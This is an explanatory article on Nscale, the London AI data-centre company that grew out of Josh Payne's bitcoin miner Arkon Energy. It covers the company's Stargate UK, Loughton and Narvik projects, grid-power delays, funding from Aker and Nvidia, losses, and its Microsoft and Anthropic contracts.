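# Nscale and Josh Payne: Britain's Stargate data-centre partner

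## Josh Payne, Arkon Energy and how Nscale's business works

Nscale is a London company that builds data centres and rents out the chips on which developers train and run AI models. Josh Payne, an Australian who ran the bitcoin-mining firm Arkon Energy, split Nscale off from it in May 2024. Its customers include Microsoft and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and in 2025 OpenAI made it a partner in two projects, Stargate UK and Stargate Norway. Stargate, OpenAI's name for its large data-centre projects, began in January 2025 as an American joint venture with Oracle, SoftBank and others, worth up to $500 billion. OpenAI then used the name for projects in partner countries. Nscale filed for a New York share listing on 18 September 2026. It has since postponed the listing until 2027, as the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reported in *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026).

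Nscale matters to AI despite being so young because the leading developers rent much of their computing. Anthropic has agreed to spend about $45 billion on capacity at Nscale's campus in West Virginia, according to a Reuters report cited in TheEnergyMag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*. Nscale has not finished the campus, where it expects the first power in the first half of 2028, and construction delays would delay Anthropic's access to the chips.

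The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, mostly made by Nvidia. They do many calculations at once, which suits the arithmetic in AI models. A neocloud is a newer cloud company that mainly rents out GPUs for AI, unlike the general clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Nscale calls itself a "hyperscaler", which usually means a company running data centres on the largest scale, but The Information called it "puny" in *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch*.

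The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they can draw, in megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW); 1 GW is 1,000 MW. Active capacity is running and earning money, while contracted capacity is what Nscale has promised to a customer and may not have built. At the end of August 2026, Nscale had about 55 MW active and roughly 1.3 GW more in development, according to the Chinese finance outlet 融中财经. Its report, *高中辍学生年薪1.55亿，他的独角兽要IPO了* (2026), drew on the prospectus that Nscale filed with the US securities regulator.

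Press reports sometimes conflate the two. The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO* gave Nscale's capacity as "831 megawatts today" and its running chips as about 25,000. If those chips used all 831 MW, each would draw 33 kilowatts. Dividing 55 MW among them gives 2.2 kilowatts each, which is believable for a modern GPU with its share of the server and the cooling. Most of the 831 MW must therefore not have been running yet.

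Two more terms come from data-centre financing. Offtake is a customer's commitment to take and pay for capacity, so a customer that only agrees to "explore" offtake has not committed to buy any. An anchor tenant is the main customer of a planned data centre, whose contract gives lenders a reason to finance it. OpenAI was to be the anchor tenant in Norway, as Bloomberg reported in *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025).

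### Payne and Arkon Energy

Payne was born in 1993 in Newcastle, New South Wales. He left high school early and worked in Hunter Valley coal mines, then on large building sites in Sydney. In 2017 he co-founded a firm that supplied workers to mines and builders. 融中财经 traced his interest in energy to these years. Nscale's official biography of him, in *Building the Next Frontier for AI*, lists recruitment, capital markets and "supercomputing infrastructure" but does not mention bitcoin.

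Nscale grew out of a Bitcoin business. Sources differ on when Payne founded Arkon Energy. High North News, in *Australian Bitcoin Company Looks Towards Northern Norwegian Energy*, gave 2019. 融中财经 gave 2020 in one place and "around 2019" in another, and added that the company took the Arkon name later.

Bitcoin miners run machines around the clock to solve computing puzzles, and the network pays the winners in new coins. Miners don't need customers, and they all sell the same coin at the same world price, so their profits depend heavily on their costs, above all electricity. Arkon Energy looked for places where renewable plants made more power than the local market could absorb. In its publicity, the company spoke of "excess renewable power in constrained electricity markets" and claimed production costs among the lowest in the sector.

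In 2022 Arkon bought Hydrokraft, which had been mining bitcoin since 2021 in Glomfjord, an industrial village in northern Norway with abundant hydropower. The site was running at 30 MW and could expand to 60 MW. Arkon had raised $28 million before the purchase, and Payne told the press that low prices for bitcoin and mining machines made it a good time to buy.

Sigurd Stormo, the local mayor, told High North News that bitcoin mining brought fewer jobs than making batteries or solar cells, and that he was "initially skeptical of this type of industry". He expected to think better of Hydrokraft if it switched to data storage, which he considered useful. Power in Glomfjord was also limited, and the municipality was looking for more to supply solar-cell, hydrogen and ammonia plants. A company that already had a working power connection therefore had an advantage over newcomers, who would have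 to queue for one.

By the end of 2023 Payne was planning the switch. He announced on LinkedIn that Arkon had secured $110 million to triple its American data-centre capacity to 300 MW and prepare an AI cloud service at its existing Norwegian site. Computer Weekly's *Nscale explained* quotes him as saying that Arkon had begun the year with 30 MW in operation and ended it with "a portfolio of 330MW in total that is funded". Most of that capacity was not yet in operation.

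### The spin-out

Arkon then tried to go public through a reverse merger with BM3EAC, a Cayman Islands shell company listed in Amsterdam. In a reverse merger, a private company combines with a listed shell company and takes over its listing. The two companies signed a term sheet on 21 February 2024. It was mostly non-binding but required both sides to negotiate only with each other for 90 days, as TheEnergyMag reported in *Bitcoin Miner Arkon Energy Plans Backdoor Listing in Europe* (2024). They abandoned the merger on 7 November 2024. In its *Directors’ Report* (2025), BM3EAC Corp. blamed market conditions and gave no further reason.

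According to BM3EAC Corp.'s notice ending the talks, the party on Arkon's side was Arkon Energy Ohio LLC. So Payne was trying to list the American mining business while setting up the AI business separately. Nscale's British company was incorporated on 29 May 2024, three months into the negotiations. Nathan Townsend, Arkon's co-founder and chief operating officer, joined its board and stayed until October 2025, as the Companies House record for *NSCALE GLOBAL HOLDINGS LIMITED* shows.

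It is hard to tell how clean Nscale's break from Arkon was. The Information wrote in March 2026 that Nscale "appears to have been independent for about six months", which would put the real separation in the autumn of 2025. The two companies came back under one parent on 4 and 5 May 2026, when Payne's companies reorganised in preparation for the listing. A new English company, Nscale Limited, became the owner of both Nscale Global Holdings and the Australian firm Arkon Energy Pty Ltd. Rijo (2026), in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*, set out this structure from the prospectus. Investors in the listed company will therefore also own part of Arkon.

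### From power to tokens

Nscale sums up its business as "power to token". A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, that language models read and write, and companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. There are four steps between the power station and the token, and Nscale is involved in all of them. One step is buying chips, and Nscale has bought or agreed to buy other companies to strengthen each of the other three.

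Nscale first secures land and electricity. In March 2026 it agreed to buy American Intelligence & Power Corporation, which owns the Monarch Compute Campus in West Virginia, a site of up to 2,250 acres (Nscale, 2026). Nscale plans 2 GW there by the first half of 2028 and about 8 GW by 2031. It will generate all of the campus's electricity on site from natural gas. In Norway it relies on hydropower from the grid.

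Nscale next needs a hall with cooling, cabling and backup systems. It can design and build one, and to do this it acquired Kontena, a maker of modular data centres, in July 2024 and later Future-tech, an engineering consultancy. It can also rent space in someone else's hall, which is known as colocation. So far it has mostly rented. Of the 55 MW active in August 2026, it leased 48 MW (87 per cent) and owned 7 MW.

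The prospectus figures contradict a common description of the company. Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies, wrote that Nscale "builds and operates its own data centers rather than leasing capacity". That fits Nscale's plans better than the capacity now running, and Nscale itself has spoken of "Nscale-owned and colocated data centres". Nscale's *Glomfjord, Norway* presents the site as the company's own AI data centre. If the prospectus counts it as owned, AI customers were using at most 7 MW there two years after the spin-out, compared with the 30 MW of bitcoin machines the site had once run.

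Nscale then buys GPUs, installs them and connects them into clusters so that thousands can work on one model. It can't use the bitcoin machines for this because their chips can only mine. GPUs cost so much that neoclouds borrow to buy them, and they can use the chips as security for the debt. Nscale has signed a $1.4 billion loan secured by GPUs, which it can draw in stages as it installs clusters in Europe.

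Finally, Nscale rents the chips out. Nscale and its Norwegian partner, Aker Narvik Holding, describe this "GPU as a service" business in a merger notice to Norway's competition authority, *Simplified notification of a concentration* (2025). Customers use the chips over the internet and pay a set price for the time used. They avoid the cost of buying GPUs, and the supplier spreads that cost over several customers. According to the notice, the Glomfjord data centre was developed only for this purpose.

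Under Nscale's largest contracts, a single customer reserves a whole cluster for years and pays for it whether or not it uses it, an arrangement the energy trade calls "take-or-pay". These contracts run for 5.7 years on average, weighted by value, according to 融中财经. These customers bring their own engineers and software and want little more than working machines. Infrastructure is still the core of the business, but Nscale adds its own software for smaller customers. Since April 2025 it has offered a service in which customers call a ready-made model and pay only for the tokens processed, so Nscale bears the cost of idle chips. It has also agreed to buy the software firm Anyscale for about $1.65 billion, The Next Web reported.

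Nscale often signs the customer before it has the hall or the chips, so it can show lenders the contract. Of the $103.4 billion in contracts that it reported at the end of August 2026, only $2.6 billion was for services already running, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026).

### What cheap power is worth

Accounts of Nscale tend to attribute its rise to cheap Norwegian electricity. A 30 MW site, the size of Glomfjord when Arkon bought it, would use about 263 gigawatt-hours a year if it ran at full power (30 MW × 8,760 hours).

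Power in northern Norway sells for around 30 øre a kilowatt-hour, roughly 3 euro cents, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Despite plenty of renewable energy, data centers split Norwegian society*. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) puts the cost at a nearby data centre at 4 to 5 cents, compared with up to 10 cents in other parts of Europe. The table also includes a price of 20 cents as an extreme case, and compares each power bill with the cost of the chips. The Information put that cost at "upward of $50 billion" per gigawatt for Nvidia-powered servers, or about $1.5 billion for 30 MW.

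| Price per kWh | Electricity for one year | As a share of $1.5 billion in chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | $7.9 million | 0.5% |
| 5 cents | $13.1 million | 0.9% |
| 10 cents | $26.3 million | 1.8% |
| 20 cents | $52.6 million | 3.5% |

Moving from 10 cents to 3 cents saves $18.4 million a year, or $105 million over a 5.7-year contract, which is 7 per cent of the price of the chips. Even compared with a price of 20 cents, the saving over the contract is about $255 million, or 17 per cent. The chip figure may be high, because Epoch AI's estimate for the Narvik data centre, $3.5 billion for 92 MW of computing equipment, implies about $1.1 billion for 30 MW. Using that lower figure changes the proportions little.

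Interest rates and delays can affect the result as much as cheap power does, or more. If Nscale borrowed the whole $1.5 billion, one extra percentage point of interest would cost it $15 million a year, most of what the cheap power saves. If it had to recover the cost of the chips evenly over 5.7 years, each month they sat idle for lack of a transformer or a cooling system would cost about $22 million, more than the cheap power saves in a year.

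Power prices matter more to a bitcoin miner. The $110 million that Arkon raised in 2023 was to add some 200 MW in the United States, or about $0.55 million per megawatt, against $50 million per megawatt for Nvidia servers. The comparison slightly understates mining's equipment costs, because Arkon also housed other miners' machines, which it did not have to buy. But with so little money tied up in equipment, a difference of several cents in the price of power could decide whether a mine made a profit. A miner can also switch off when power is expensive, whereas an AI customer has paid for machines that keep running.

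Cheap power still helps Nscale, because its direct costs exceed its revenue. In the first half of 2026 those costs were $189.6 million before depreciation, on revenue of $140.6 million. Cold air and water at Glomfjord also reduce the electricity needed for cooling. But Arkon's experience in finding sites with power and putting them to use quickly was more valuable to Nscale. Other miners have made the same move. CoreWeave, now one of the largest neoclouds, started by mining ether, a rival currency to bitcoin, while IREN and Crusoe started by mining bitcoin.

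At the West Virginia campus, Nscale has put speed ahead of the renewable power that Arkon was known for. The usual equipment for a gas-fired power station of that size has a waiting list of years, so Nscale plans to link roughly 1,000 smaller Caterpillar generators, of a type already used on oil rigs, which it can get sooner.

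## The data centres in Britain and Norway: what was announced and what was built

Between late July and mid-September 2025, Nscale announced three large data-centre projects in Norway and Britain, which press accounts often confuse. Stargate Norway, at Narvik in the far north, was a project with OpenAI and the Norwegian industrial investor Aker. Stargate UK was a project with OpenAI and Nvidia. The third, at Loughton in Essex, was for Microsoft and did not involve OpenAI. Nscale announced both British projects in one package during Donald Trump's state visit, but described Stargate UK as separate from Loughton. The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026) included the Loughton site in its history of Stargate UK.

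### Stargate UK

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) proposed running the company's models on computers in Britain for users who care which country's law applies, such as public services, banks and national security bodies. Nvidia would provide the chips and Nscale the data centres. OpenAI expected to use several sites but named only Cobalt Park, a business park near Newcastle. The park was to join a new AI Growth Zone, an area where the government promises data-centre developers faster planning approval and access to power.

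OpenAI said it would "explore offtake up to 8,000 GPUs in Q1 2026", with the potential to reach 31,000 "over time", but it did not commit to rent any. Its agreement with the British government two months earlier was also non-binding. Some later accounts made the plan sound firmer. The Next Web, for example, wrote that the project had "promised" up to 8,000 GPUs in north-east England by the first quarter of 2026.

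The announcement gave no figure for power. Nscale's plan for Loughton allowed about 2.2 kilowatts for each GPU. At that rate, 8,000 GPUs would need some 17 MW and 31,000 would need 67 MW. Cobalt Park has about 35 MW of data-centre capacity, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*. The first 8,000 GPUs might have fitted there if half of that capacity had been free, but the full 31,000 would have needed new buildings or other sites. When Computer Weekly checked in April 2026, nobody was building more data-centre capacity at the park or had applied for planning permission to do so.

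OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026. It said it would "continue to explore" the project and go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026).

British industrial electricity costs roughly four times as much as electricity in the United States or Norway, according to The Next Web. If OpenAI's supplier paid 20 cents a kilowatt-hour instead of 5, running the first 8,000 GPUs would cost about $23 million more a year. Over five years, the extra cost would equal 13 per cent of the price of the chips, which is reason enough to prefer another country. But the price of electricity does not explain why OpenAI changed course seven months after September 2025, because British electricity was already expensive then.

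Computer Weekly reported that OpenAI mainly meant copyright when it cited "regulation". The government had intended to let AI companies train models on copyrighted works, but after strong opposition from musicians and other artists, it adopted a holding position in late March 2026 that kept the works closed to AI companies. This matters to a company that wants to train models in Britain, but it had less bearing on Stargate UK, which was meant to run models that OpenAI had already trained. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the regulatory explanation "laughable" because other European countries have similar copyright problems. He thought energy costs and overstretched investment plans were more likely reasons.

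Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer of the British government, accepted both of OpenAI's reasons as real but thought they were "unlikely to be the whole story". He told Computer Weekly that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and had reason to limit its risks, and that a pause might also win it clearer support from ministers. Bloomberg likewise linked the pause to spending cuts before the listing. What happened in Norway supports this explanation, because power is cheap there and OpenAI did not sign a contract with Nscale there either.

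The British government had not been checking whether such projects were real. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told the Guardian in March 2026 that it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments". Ministers announced more large AI investments at London Tech Week in June, including pledges from the chipmaker AMD and the AI cloud company Nebius. Nscale continued a smaller project with BT and Nvidia for up to 14 MW at three existing BT sites.

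In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key Stargate UK site before the announcement. This is less surprising given that OpenAI had agreed only to explore renting capacity. By October, AFP was reporting that OpenAI "withdrew" from the partnership, in a story BNN Bloomberg carried as *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026). OpenAI said it was "pausing". Because it had not committed to buying capacity, the difference has had little practical effect so far.

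### Loughton

Nscale's planned data centre in Loughton, on the north-eastern edge of London, had a customer from the start. In September 2025, Nscale and Microsoft said they had "entered a commitment" for a 50 MW site, which Nscale could expand to 90 MW. It would first house 23,040 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which Microsoft would use for Azure, its cloud service, across Britain. Nscale said the site would be the country's largest AI supercomputer, and Keir Starmer, then prime minister, spoke of the "largest UK sovereign AI data centre".

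Nscale first planned to open the Loughton site by the end of 2026. In the September announcement, it said the chips would be delivered in the first quarter of 2027. In March 2026 Aisha Down, a Guardian reporter, visited the site and found a working scaffolding yard, with no sign of construction. A data centre of this size usually takes more than a year to build, so the opening date was already doubtful.

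Down also found that the land register still listed another company as the owner, although Nscale had said it had bought the site. This is weaker evidence than the scaffolding, because in England the register can lag months behind a sale. She also found that a government press release had described a £1.9 billion investment contract with Nscale that nobody had signed.

#### Why the site has no power

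A developer in Britain that wants 50 MW has to apply to the company that runs the local network or, for the largest loads, for a direct connection to the national high-voltage network. Engineers then work out whether the lines and substations could carry the new load at the busiest hour, on top of the capacity already promised to other customers. If a local connection would also strain the high-voltage lines that feed the area, the national system operator and the owner of those lines have to assess it. The applicant then receives an offer with a price, a list of necessary works and a connection date. If it accepts, it pays a deposit and joins the queue.

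If the network has spare capacity, the remaining work may be little more than a cable and a substation. Otherwise, the network companies must first reinforce it, for instance with new transformers or a new high-voltage substation. These need land, planning permission and equipment that can take years to arrive. Some projects in the queue will never be built, and they can hold up the projects behind them.

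Grid officials told Nscale that they did not expect to supply power to its Loughton data centre until the 2030s, the Telegraph reported on 18 October 2026, according to a Reuters summary in The Express Tribune, *Microsoft pulls out of UK data center deal with Nscale, Telegraph reports* (2026). Nscale called the problem a "London-wide grid issue", which suggests that the shortage was in the high-voltage network around the capital and that Nscale could not have fixed it by paying for a better cable to its site.

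The same Telegraph story revealed that Microsoft had ended its agreement for the site, but gave no reason. The next day Microsoft confirmed the decision, saying that it concerned "a single site" and that the company remained committed to Nscale. The Norwegian journalist Seglsten (2026), in *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt*, attributed the withdrawal to the delay in getting power. That is the most likely explanation, because Microsoft had ordered GB300 chips for early 2027, and they would be several generations old by the 2030s.

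Microsoft may also have wanted less from Nscale in general. In early November the Financial Times reported that Microsoft had dropped an option to more than double its contract at Nscale's Texas site, a decision that London's grid could not explain. But Microsoft did not break a contract by turning down the option, and AFP cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that Loughton was only a small part of what Microsoft had agreed to rent from Nscale.

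Nscale says it remains committed to Loughton and is "exploring alternative power sources", which its statement did not name, as well as other places to expand in Britain. In West Virginia it plans to make its own electricity from gas. To do the same at Loughton, where the site is next to a town on the edge of London, it would need a large enough gas supply, planning permission and an environmental permit.

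The Next Web defended Nscale in July 2026, before Microsoft left. It described a £2 billion data centre that could not get the electricity to switch on, and wrote that the problem "is not really Nscale's. It is Britain's." Slashdot's *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays* (2026) reproduced the passage. Whether that is fair depends on what Nscale had secured when it announced the site. If it had an offer of power for 2026 or 2027 and the grid companies later moved the date, it was largely unlucky. If it had no firm date, it promised Microsoft and the public a data centre without securing the power, which Payne's companies were supposed to be good at finding. Long waits for grid connections around London were already well known, so promising to open within about 18 months was risky in either case.

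### Stargate Norway

The Norwegian project was announced first, on 31 July 2025, and was OpenAI's first data-centre project in Europe. The site is at Kvandal, just outside Narvik and about 220 kilometres north of the Arctic Circle. Nscale, Aker and OpenAI aimed to have 100,000 Nvidia GPUs there by the end of 2026 (Nscale, 2025). They planned 230 MW of capacity and hoped to add another 290 MW later. A closed-loop liquid system would cool the chips, and local businesses could use the waste heat.

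Water Power Magazine listed the reasons for choosing Kvandal: plenty of hydropower, little local demand and few lines to carry the surplus elsewhere. Arkon had looked for the same conditions when it mined bitcoin. Power producers in the north can't send all their surplus to southern Norway or abroad, where buyers would pay more, so they sell it cheaply nearby. Hydropower with reservoirs also suits a data centre better than wind, because the chips run day and night and the hydropower operator can release water whenever they need electricity.

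Nscale and Aker planned to own the data centre equally through a joint venture, with Nscale designing, building and running it. Each partner was to put about $500 million into the first 20 MW, including $250 million in equity, according to Global Construction Review's *OpenAI, Nscale and Aker to build massive ‘Stargate’ datacentre in Norway*. That is about $1 billion in total, or $50 million per megawatt. At that rate the full 230 MW would cost $11.5 billion, so the partners had arranged money for less than a tenth of the plan. They needed an anchor tenant before they could borrow the rest.

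OpenAI seemed to be that customer. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Launches Stargate in Europe With Norwegian Deal* (2025), it had "agreed to be an anchor customer". OpenAI used looser wording in *Introducing Stargate Norway*, saying that it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", with an option to take more later. OpenAI was to take about half of the capacity, or 115 MW, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*.

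Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Nscale discussed a contract but never finalized one. Microsoft had committed $6.2 billion to capacity at the same site. In March 2026 Nscale absorbed the joint venture and became the project's sole manager, as Esrot's *Microsoft agrees data centre deal in Norway* (2026) noted. Aker kept an interest as a shareholder in Nscale.

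On 14 April, five days after OpenAI paused Stargate UK, Nscale (2026) announced that Microsoft would rent more than 30,000 additional GPUs at Narvik. Nscale is to deliver the GPUs, which are from Nvidia's Rubin generation, the successor to the GB300, in 2027. Microsoft took the capacity meant for OpenAI. If 30,000 chips used all 115 MW of that capacity, each would have 3.8 kilowatts, compared with 2.2 for a GB300 at Loughton. Rubin chips draw more power, so the order could account for most of OpenAI's former share.

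This also affects the target of 100,000 GPUs. At 3.8 kilowatts per chip, 230 MW would supply only about 60,000 Rubin chips, though each does more work than an older chip. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* called the Microsoft deal "a far cry from the original plans", partly because of the smaller number of chips, but megawatts are a better measure than chip counts of whether Nscale is keeping to its plan.

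OpenAI has no contract of its own at Narvik. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company would lease the capacity through Microsoft, which Techzine described as the cheaper arrangement. OpenAI may still run its models there as Microsoft's customer, but not on the additional chips before 2027.

A photo caption in Seglsten's article of 5 November suggests that Nscale was still building at Narvik in the autumn of 2026. According to the prospectus, Nscale owned just 7 MW of active capacity worldwide at the end of August. If it counts Narvik as its own, at most 7 MW of the planned 230 MW was in use there, and less if the 7 MW includes Glomfjord. Nscale had only about 25,000 chips running worldwide, a quarter of the number it had planned for Narvik alone by the end of the year.

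Some reports of trouble in Norway concern Glomfjord, the former bitcoin site. In October, Wheatley (2026), in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*, mentioned cooling leaks, regulatory hurdles and a fire at a Norwegian facility that he did not name. The details match those in ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода* (2026), which placed the problems at Glomfjord and put the likely delay at half a year.

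### Why Narvik went ahead and Loughton did not

| Project | Plan and promised date | Customer's commitment | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UK (Cobalt Park and unnamed sites) | Up to 8,000 GPUs in early 2026, perhaps 31,000 later; no power figure | OpenAI agreed to "explore" renting | Paused since April; no sign of construction |
| Loughton | 50 MW, later 90 MW; 23,040 GPUs; first due in late 2026, then early 2027 | Microsoft committed, then left in October 2026 | No customer announced to replace Microsoft; no grid power expected until the 2030s |
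| Stargate Norway (Narvik) | 230 MW, later 520 MW; 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026 | OpenAI never signed; Microsoft committed $6.2 billion, then ordered over 30,000 more GPUs | Under construction; probably 7 MW or less running at the end of August |

Nscale lost its intended customer at both Narvik and Loughton. At Narvik it could offer the same capacity to Microsoft, because a data centre there could get electricity within a year or two. At Loughton it had nothing to offer another customer for 2027, since any tenant would have faced the same wait for grid power. A lack of demand does not explain the different results, because Microsoft wanted Nscale's chips in both places.

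At Loughton, too, delay mattered more than the price of power. For 50 MW, paying 20 cents a kilowatt-hour instead of 5 would add about $66 million a year. Microsoft and Nscale could have foreseen this when they chose the site, and might have accepted it to have computing close to London's businesses. But waiting until the 2030s for power would leave about $2.5 billion of chips without electricity for years, or mean not buying them at all.

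Narvik also had a funding partner in Aker, which agreed to help pay for the first 20 MW before any customer had signed, so the project did not depend entirely on OpenAI's decision. Nscale is still far behind its original timetable there, and much of the capacity Microsoft has ordered is not due until 2027.

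## Funding, customers, board and control

Aker, Nscale's partner at Narvik, led two of the share sales that have paid for Nscale's growth. Private companies call these rounds Series A, B and C. Since the summer of 2026, Nscale has relied more on borrowing.

| Date | Type of funding | Amount | Investors or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Series A shares | $155 million | Expansion of its data centres |
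| September 2025 | Series B shares | $1.1 billion | Led by Aker; Nvidia, Nokia and Point72 took part |
| March 2026 | Series C shares | $2 billion, including a $433 million advance | Led by Aker and 8090 Industries |
| August 2026 | Project financing | About $3 billion | Data centres in Texas and North Carolina |
| September 2026 | Convertible notes | $3.36 billion | Led by the hedge fund Third Point, with a large share from Nvidia |

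PYMNTS's *Nscale Aims to Raise $2.7 Billion to Build AI Infrastructure* also reports a $30 million seed round in December 2023. Nscale's British company did not exist until May 2024, so the money presumably went into the AI business while it was still part of Arkon.

Bloomberg reported that Aker put $285 million of cash and land into the Series B for 9.3 per cent of Nscale, which implies a valuation of about $3.1 billion. Nscale said it would use the new funding for "projects like Stargate UK and Stargate Norway", but OpenAI never signed a contract for either. Less than six months after the Series B, the Series C investors valued the company at $14.6 billion, according to Nscale (2026). Nscale had signed $38 billion of customer contracts by the end of 2025, which probably explains much of the rise. Some of the Series C money had arrived in October 2025, when Blue Owl, Dell, Nvidia, Nokia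 and others paid $433 million for shares they would receive later, according to PYMNTS's *AI Hyperscaler Nscale Aims to Raise $2 Billion*.

Nscale owed $137.4 million at the end of June 2026. Three months later it owed $5.5 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*, which cites the amended prospectus of 12 November. The project financing and notes that had closed by the end of September add up to almost exactly the increase. Nscale can also draw on the $1.4 billion loan secured by GPUs and on a $900 million revolving credit facility, which works like an overdraft. It announced the facility in July, according to PYMNTS's *Nscale Targets $3 Billion IPO as AI Data Center Demand Soars*.

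### The convertible notes and Nvidia

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares, often when the borrower lists on a stock exchange. Forkast described terms, reported before the deal, that would let the lenders convert at a double-digit discount to the listing price and at a valuation of no more than $30 billion for Nscale.

Under those terms, a low valuation at listing would heavily dilute existing shareholders. These examples assume that all $3.36 billion of notes convert and the discount is 10 per cent. If Nscale listed at $35 billion, the $30 billion cap would apply and the lenders would get 11 per cent of the company. If it listed at $17.5 billion, they would convert at a valuation of $15.75 billion and get 21 per cent.

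Third Point led the financing, but Nvidia appears to be the largest lender. When Nscale announced the notes on 25 September, it said $2.36 billion had closed and that it expected another $1 billion from Nvidia in mid-November. The first prospectus also listed only $1 billion from Nvidia. After the November amendment, Bloomberg put Nvidia's total commitment at $2 billion, or about 60 per cent of the notes.

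Nvidia also makes most of the chips that Nscale buys and has agreed to rent $1.2 billion of computing capacity from it (Young, 2026, *Nscale founder Josh Payne in line for $350m payout after US float*). Much of what Nvidia invests can therefore come back to it as chip sales. The demand for Nscale's services is still real, since Microsoft and Anthropic account for most of its contracts. But if Nvidia changes its plans, Nscale could lose a lender and a customer together.

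In its amended prospectus, Nscale warned that the chipmaker Nvidia does not have to "give us priority allocation, favorable pricing or early access to new products". Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on the day Nscale filed the amended prospectus. Investors expected Nvidia to make fewer deals after he left, and The Information reported that deals at Nscale depended on Nvidia continuing to invest at the same pace, according to Dina.

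Nvidia will have less formal power over Nscale than its investment might suggest. It will be the only holder of a class of non-voting shares, while every ordinary share will carry one vote, according to Rijo's account of the September prospectus. Nvidia also supplies Nscale's competitors, so it may not want a large say in running one of its customers. Its control over chips and further funding still gives it influence that a small voting shareholder would lack.

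### Revenue and losses

In the first half of 2026, Nscale lost $1.02 billion on revenue of $140.6 million. Direct costs and spending on product and technology exceeded revenue by about $100 million, so about $920 million of the loss came from other items. Interest was probably a small part of that, because Nscale had little debt before July.

Much of the loss was probably non-cash, meaning that Nscale recorded a cost without paying anyone at the time. Companies record such costs when they give staff shares, when their equipment loses value, or when a rising share price makes their promises to investors more expensive. Nscale lost $368.9 million in the first half of 2025, about twice the $185 million its announced funding rounds had raised by then, so it could hardly have paid the whole amount in cash.

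A large non-cash loss is less alarming than a large cash loss, but Nscale can still spend far more cash in a year than it reports as a loss. When it buys GPUs, accountants spread the cost over the years in which it will use them, while the supplier wants payment much sooner.

Nscale expects to report revenue of $307.5 million for the first nine months of 2026, up from $21.3 million a year earlier. That implies third-quarter revenue of about $167 million, more than in the whole first half. The net loss for the nine months was $1.69 billion.

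Even this growth is far below what investors were told to expect. The Information obtained forecasts that Goldman Sachs had prepared for Nscale's fundraising, which projected revenue of $1.5 billion in 2026 and $30 billion in 2027. To reach the 2026 figure, Nscale would need about $1.2 billion in revenue in the fourth quarter, seven times its third-quarter revenue. The 2027 figure assumed that Nscale would complete its purchase of the West Virginia campus. It has completed the purchase but has not yet raised the money to build there.

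### How much of the order book is running

Nscale's $103.4 billion of contracts at the end of August is the total that customers may pay over several years.

| Date | Active contracts | Active and signed contracts | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $0.5 billion | $38.0 billion | 1.3% |
| 31 August 2026 | $2.6 billion | $103.4 billion | 2.5% |
| 12 November 2026 | $6.4 billion | $105.8 billion | 6.0% |

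The value of Nscale's active contracts more than doubled between August and November, so the company is bringing capacity into service. About 50,000 GPUs were running by mid-November, twice the number reported in the summer. In total, Nscale had 461,000 GPUs running or under contract.

Microsoft accounted for $43.8 billion of the August total and Anthropic for $44.6 billion, together 85 per cent. Microsoft's agreements run until 2033. The total kept growing after Microsoft left the Loughton project in October, so either that site contributed little to it or new contracts offset its loss.

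Microsoft can pay its bills from an established business and has already taken over capacity meant for OpenAI at Narvik. It also runs its own data centres, so it can do without Nscale if it has to. Anthropic's contract is slightly larger than Microsoft's, but it depends on a single campus that Nscale has not yet paid for.

### The Anthropic contract

Anthropic has agreed to rent computing capacity at the Monarch campus in West Virginia for six years and may pay up to $44.6 billion. Nscale has to do several things before it receives that money.

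Nscale already has the land for the campus, which came with the company it agreed to buy in March. The campus accounts for much of the 10 GW of potential power that Nscale lists for its sites. Nscale has not published a separate capacity figure for Anthropic, but the contract probably covers a minority of the 2 GW planned for the first phase. Nscale's active or contracted capacity rose from 831 MW shortly before the deal to 1.37 GW at the end of August, so Anthropic's share is unlikely to be much more than 540 MW.

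Nscale will need at least $30 billion in debt and equity to finish the data centre for Anthropic, according to *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (Eastmoney, 东方财富网, 2026). The funding rounds, loans and credit facilities described above total about $12 billion, much of which Nscale has already committed elsewhere. In September it had no binding commitments for the financing that the Anthropic contracts required. Later that month it announced the convertible notes but did not say whether they would help pay for Monarch, EconoTimes noted.

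Nscale must then build the power station, the halls and the computer clusters. If the roughly 1,000 gas generators it plans to use are for the first 2 GW, each will supply about 2 MW. Unlike Loughton, the campus doesn't have to wait for a large grid connection, but it needs a reliable gas supply and enough spare generators to keep running during repairs. The price of gas matters less. For 540 MW running all year, each extra cent per kilowatt-hour would cost $47 million, while Anthropic would pay about $7.4 billion a year.

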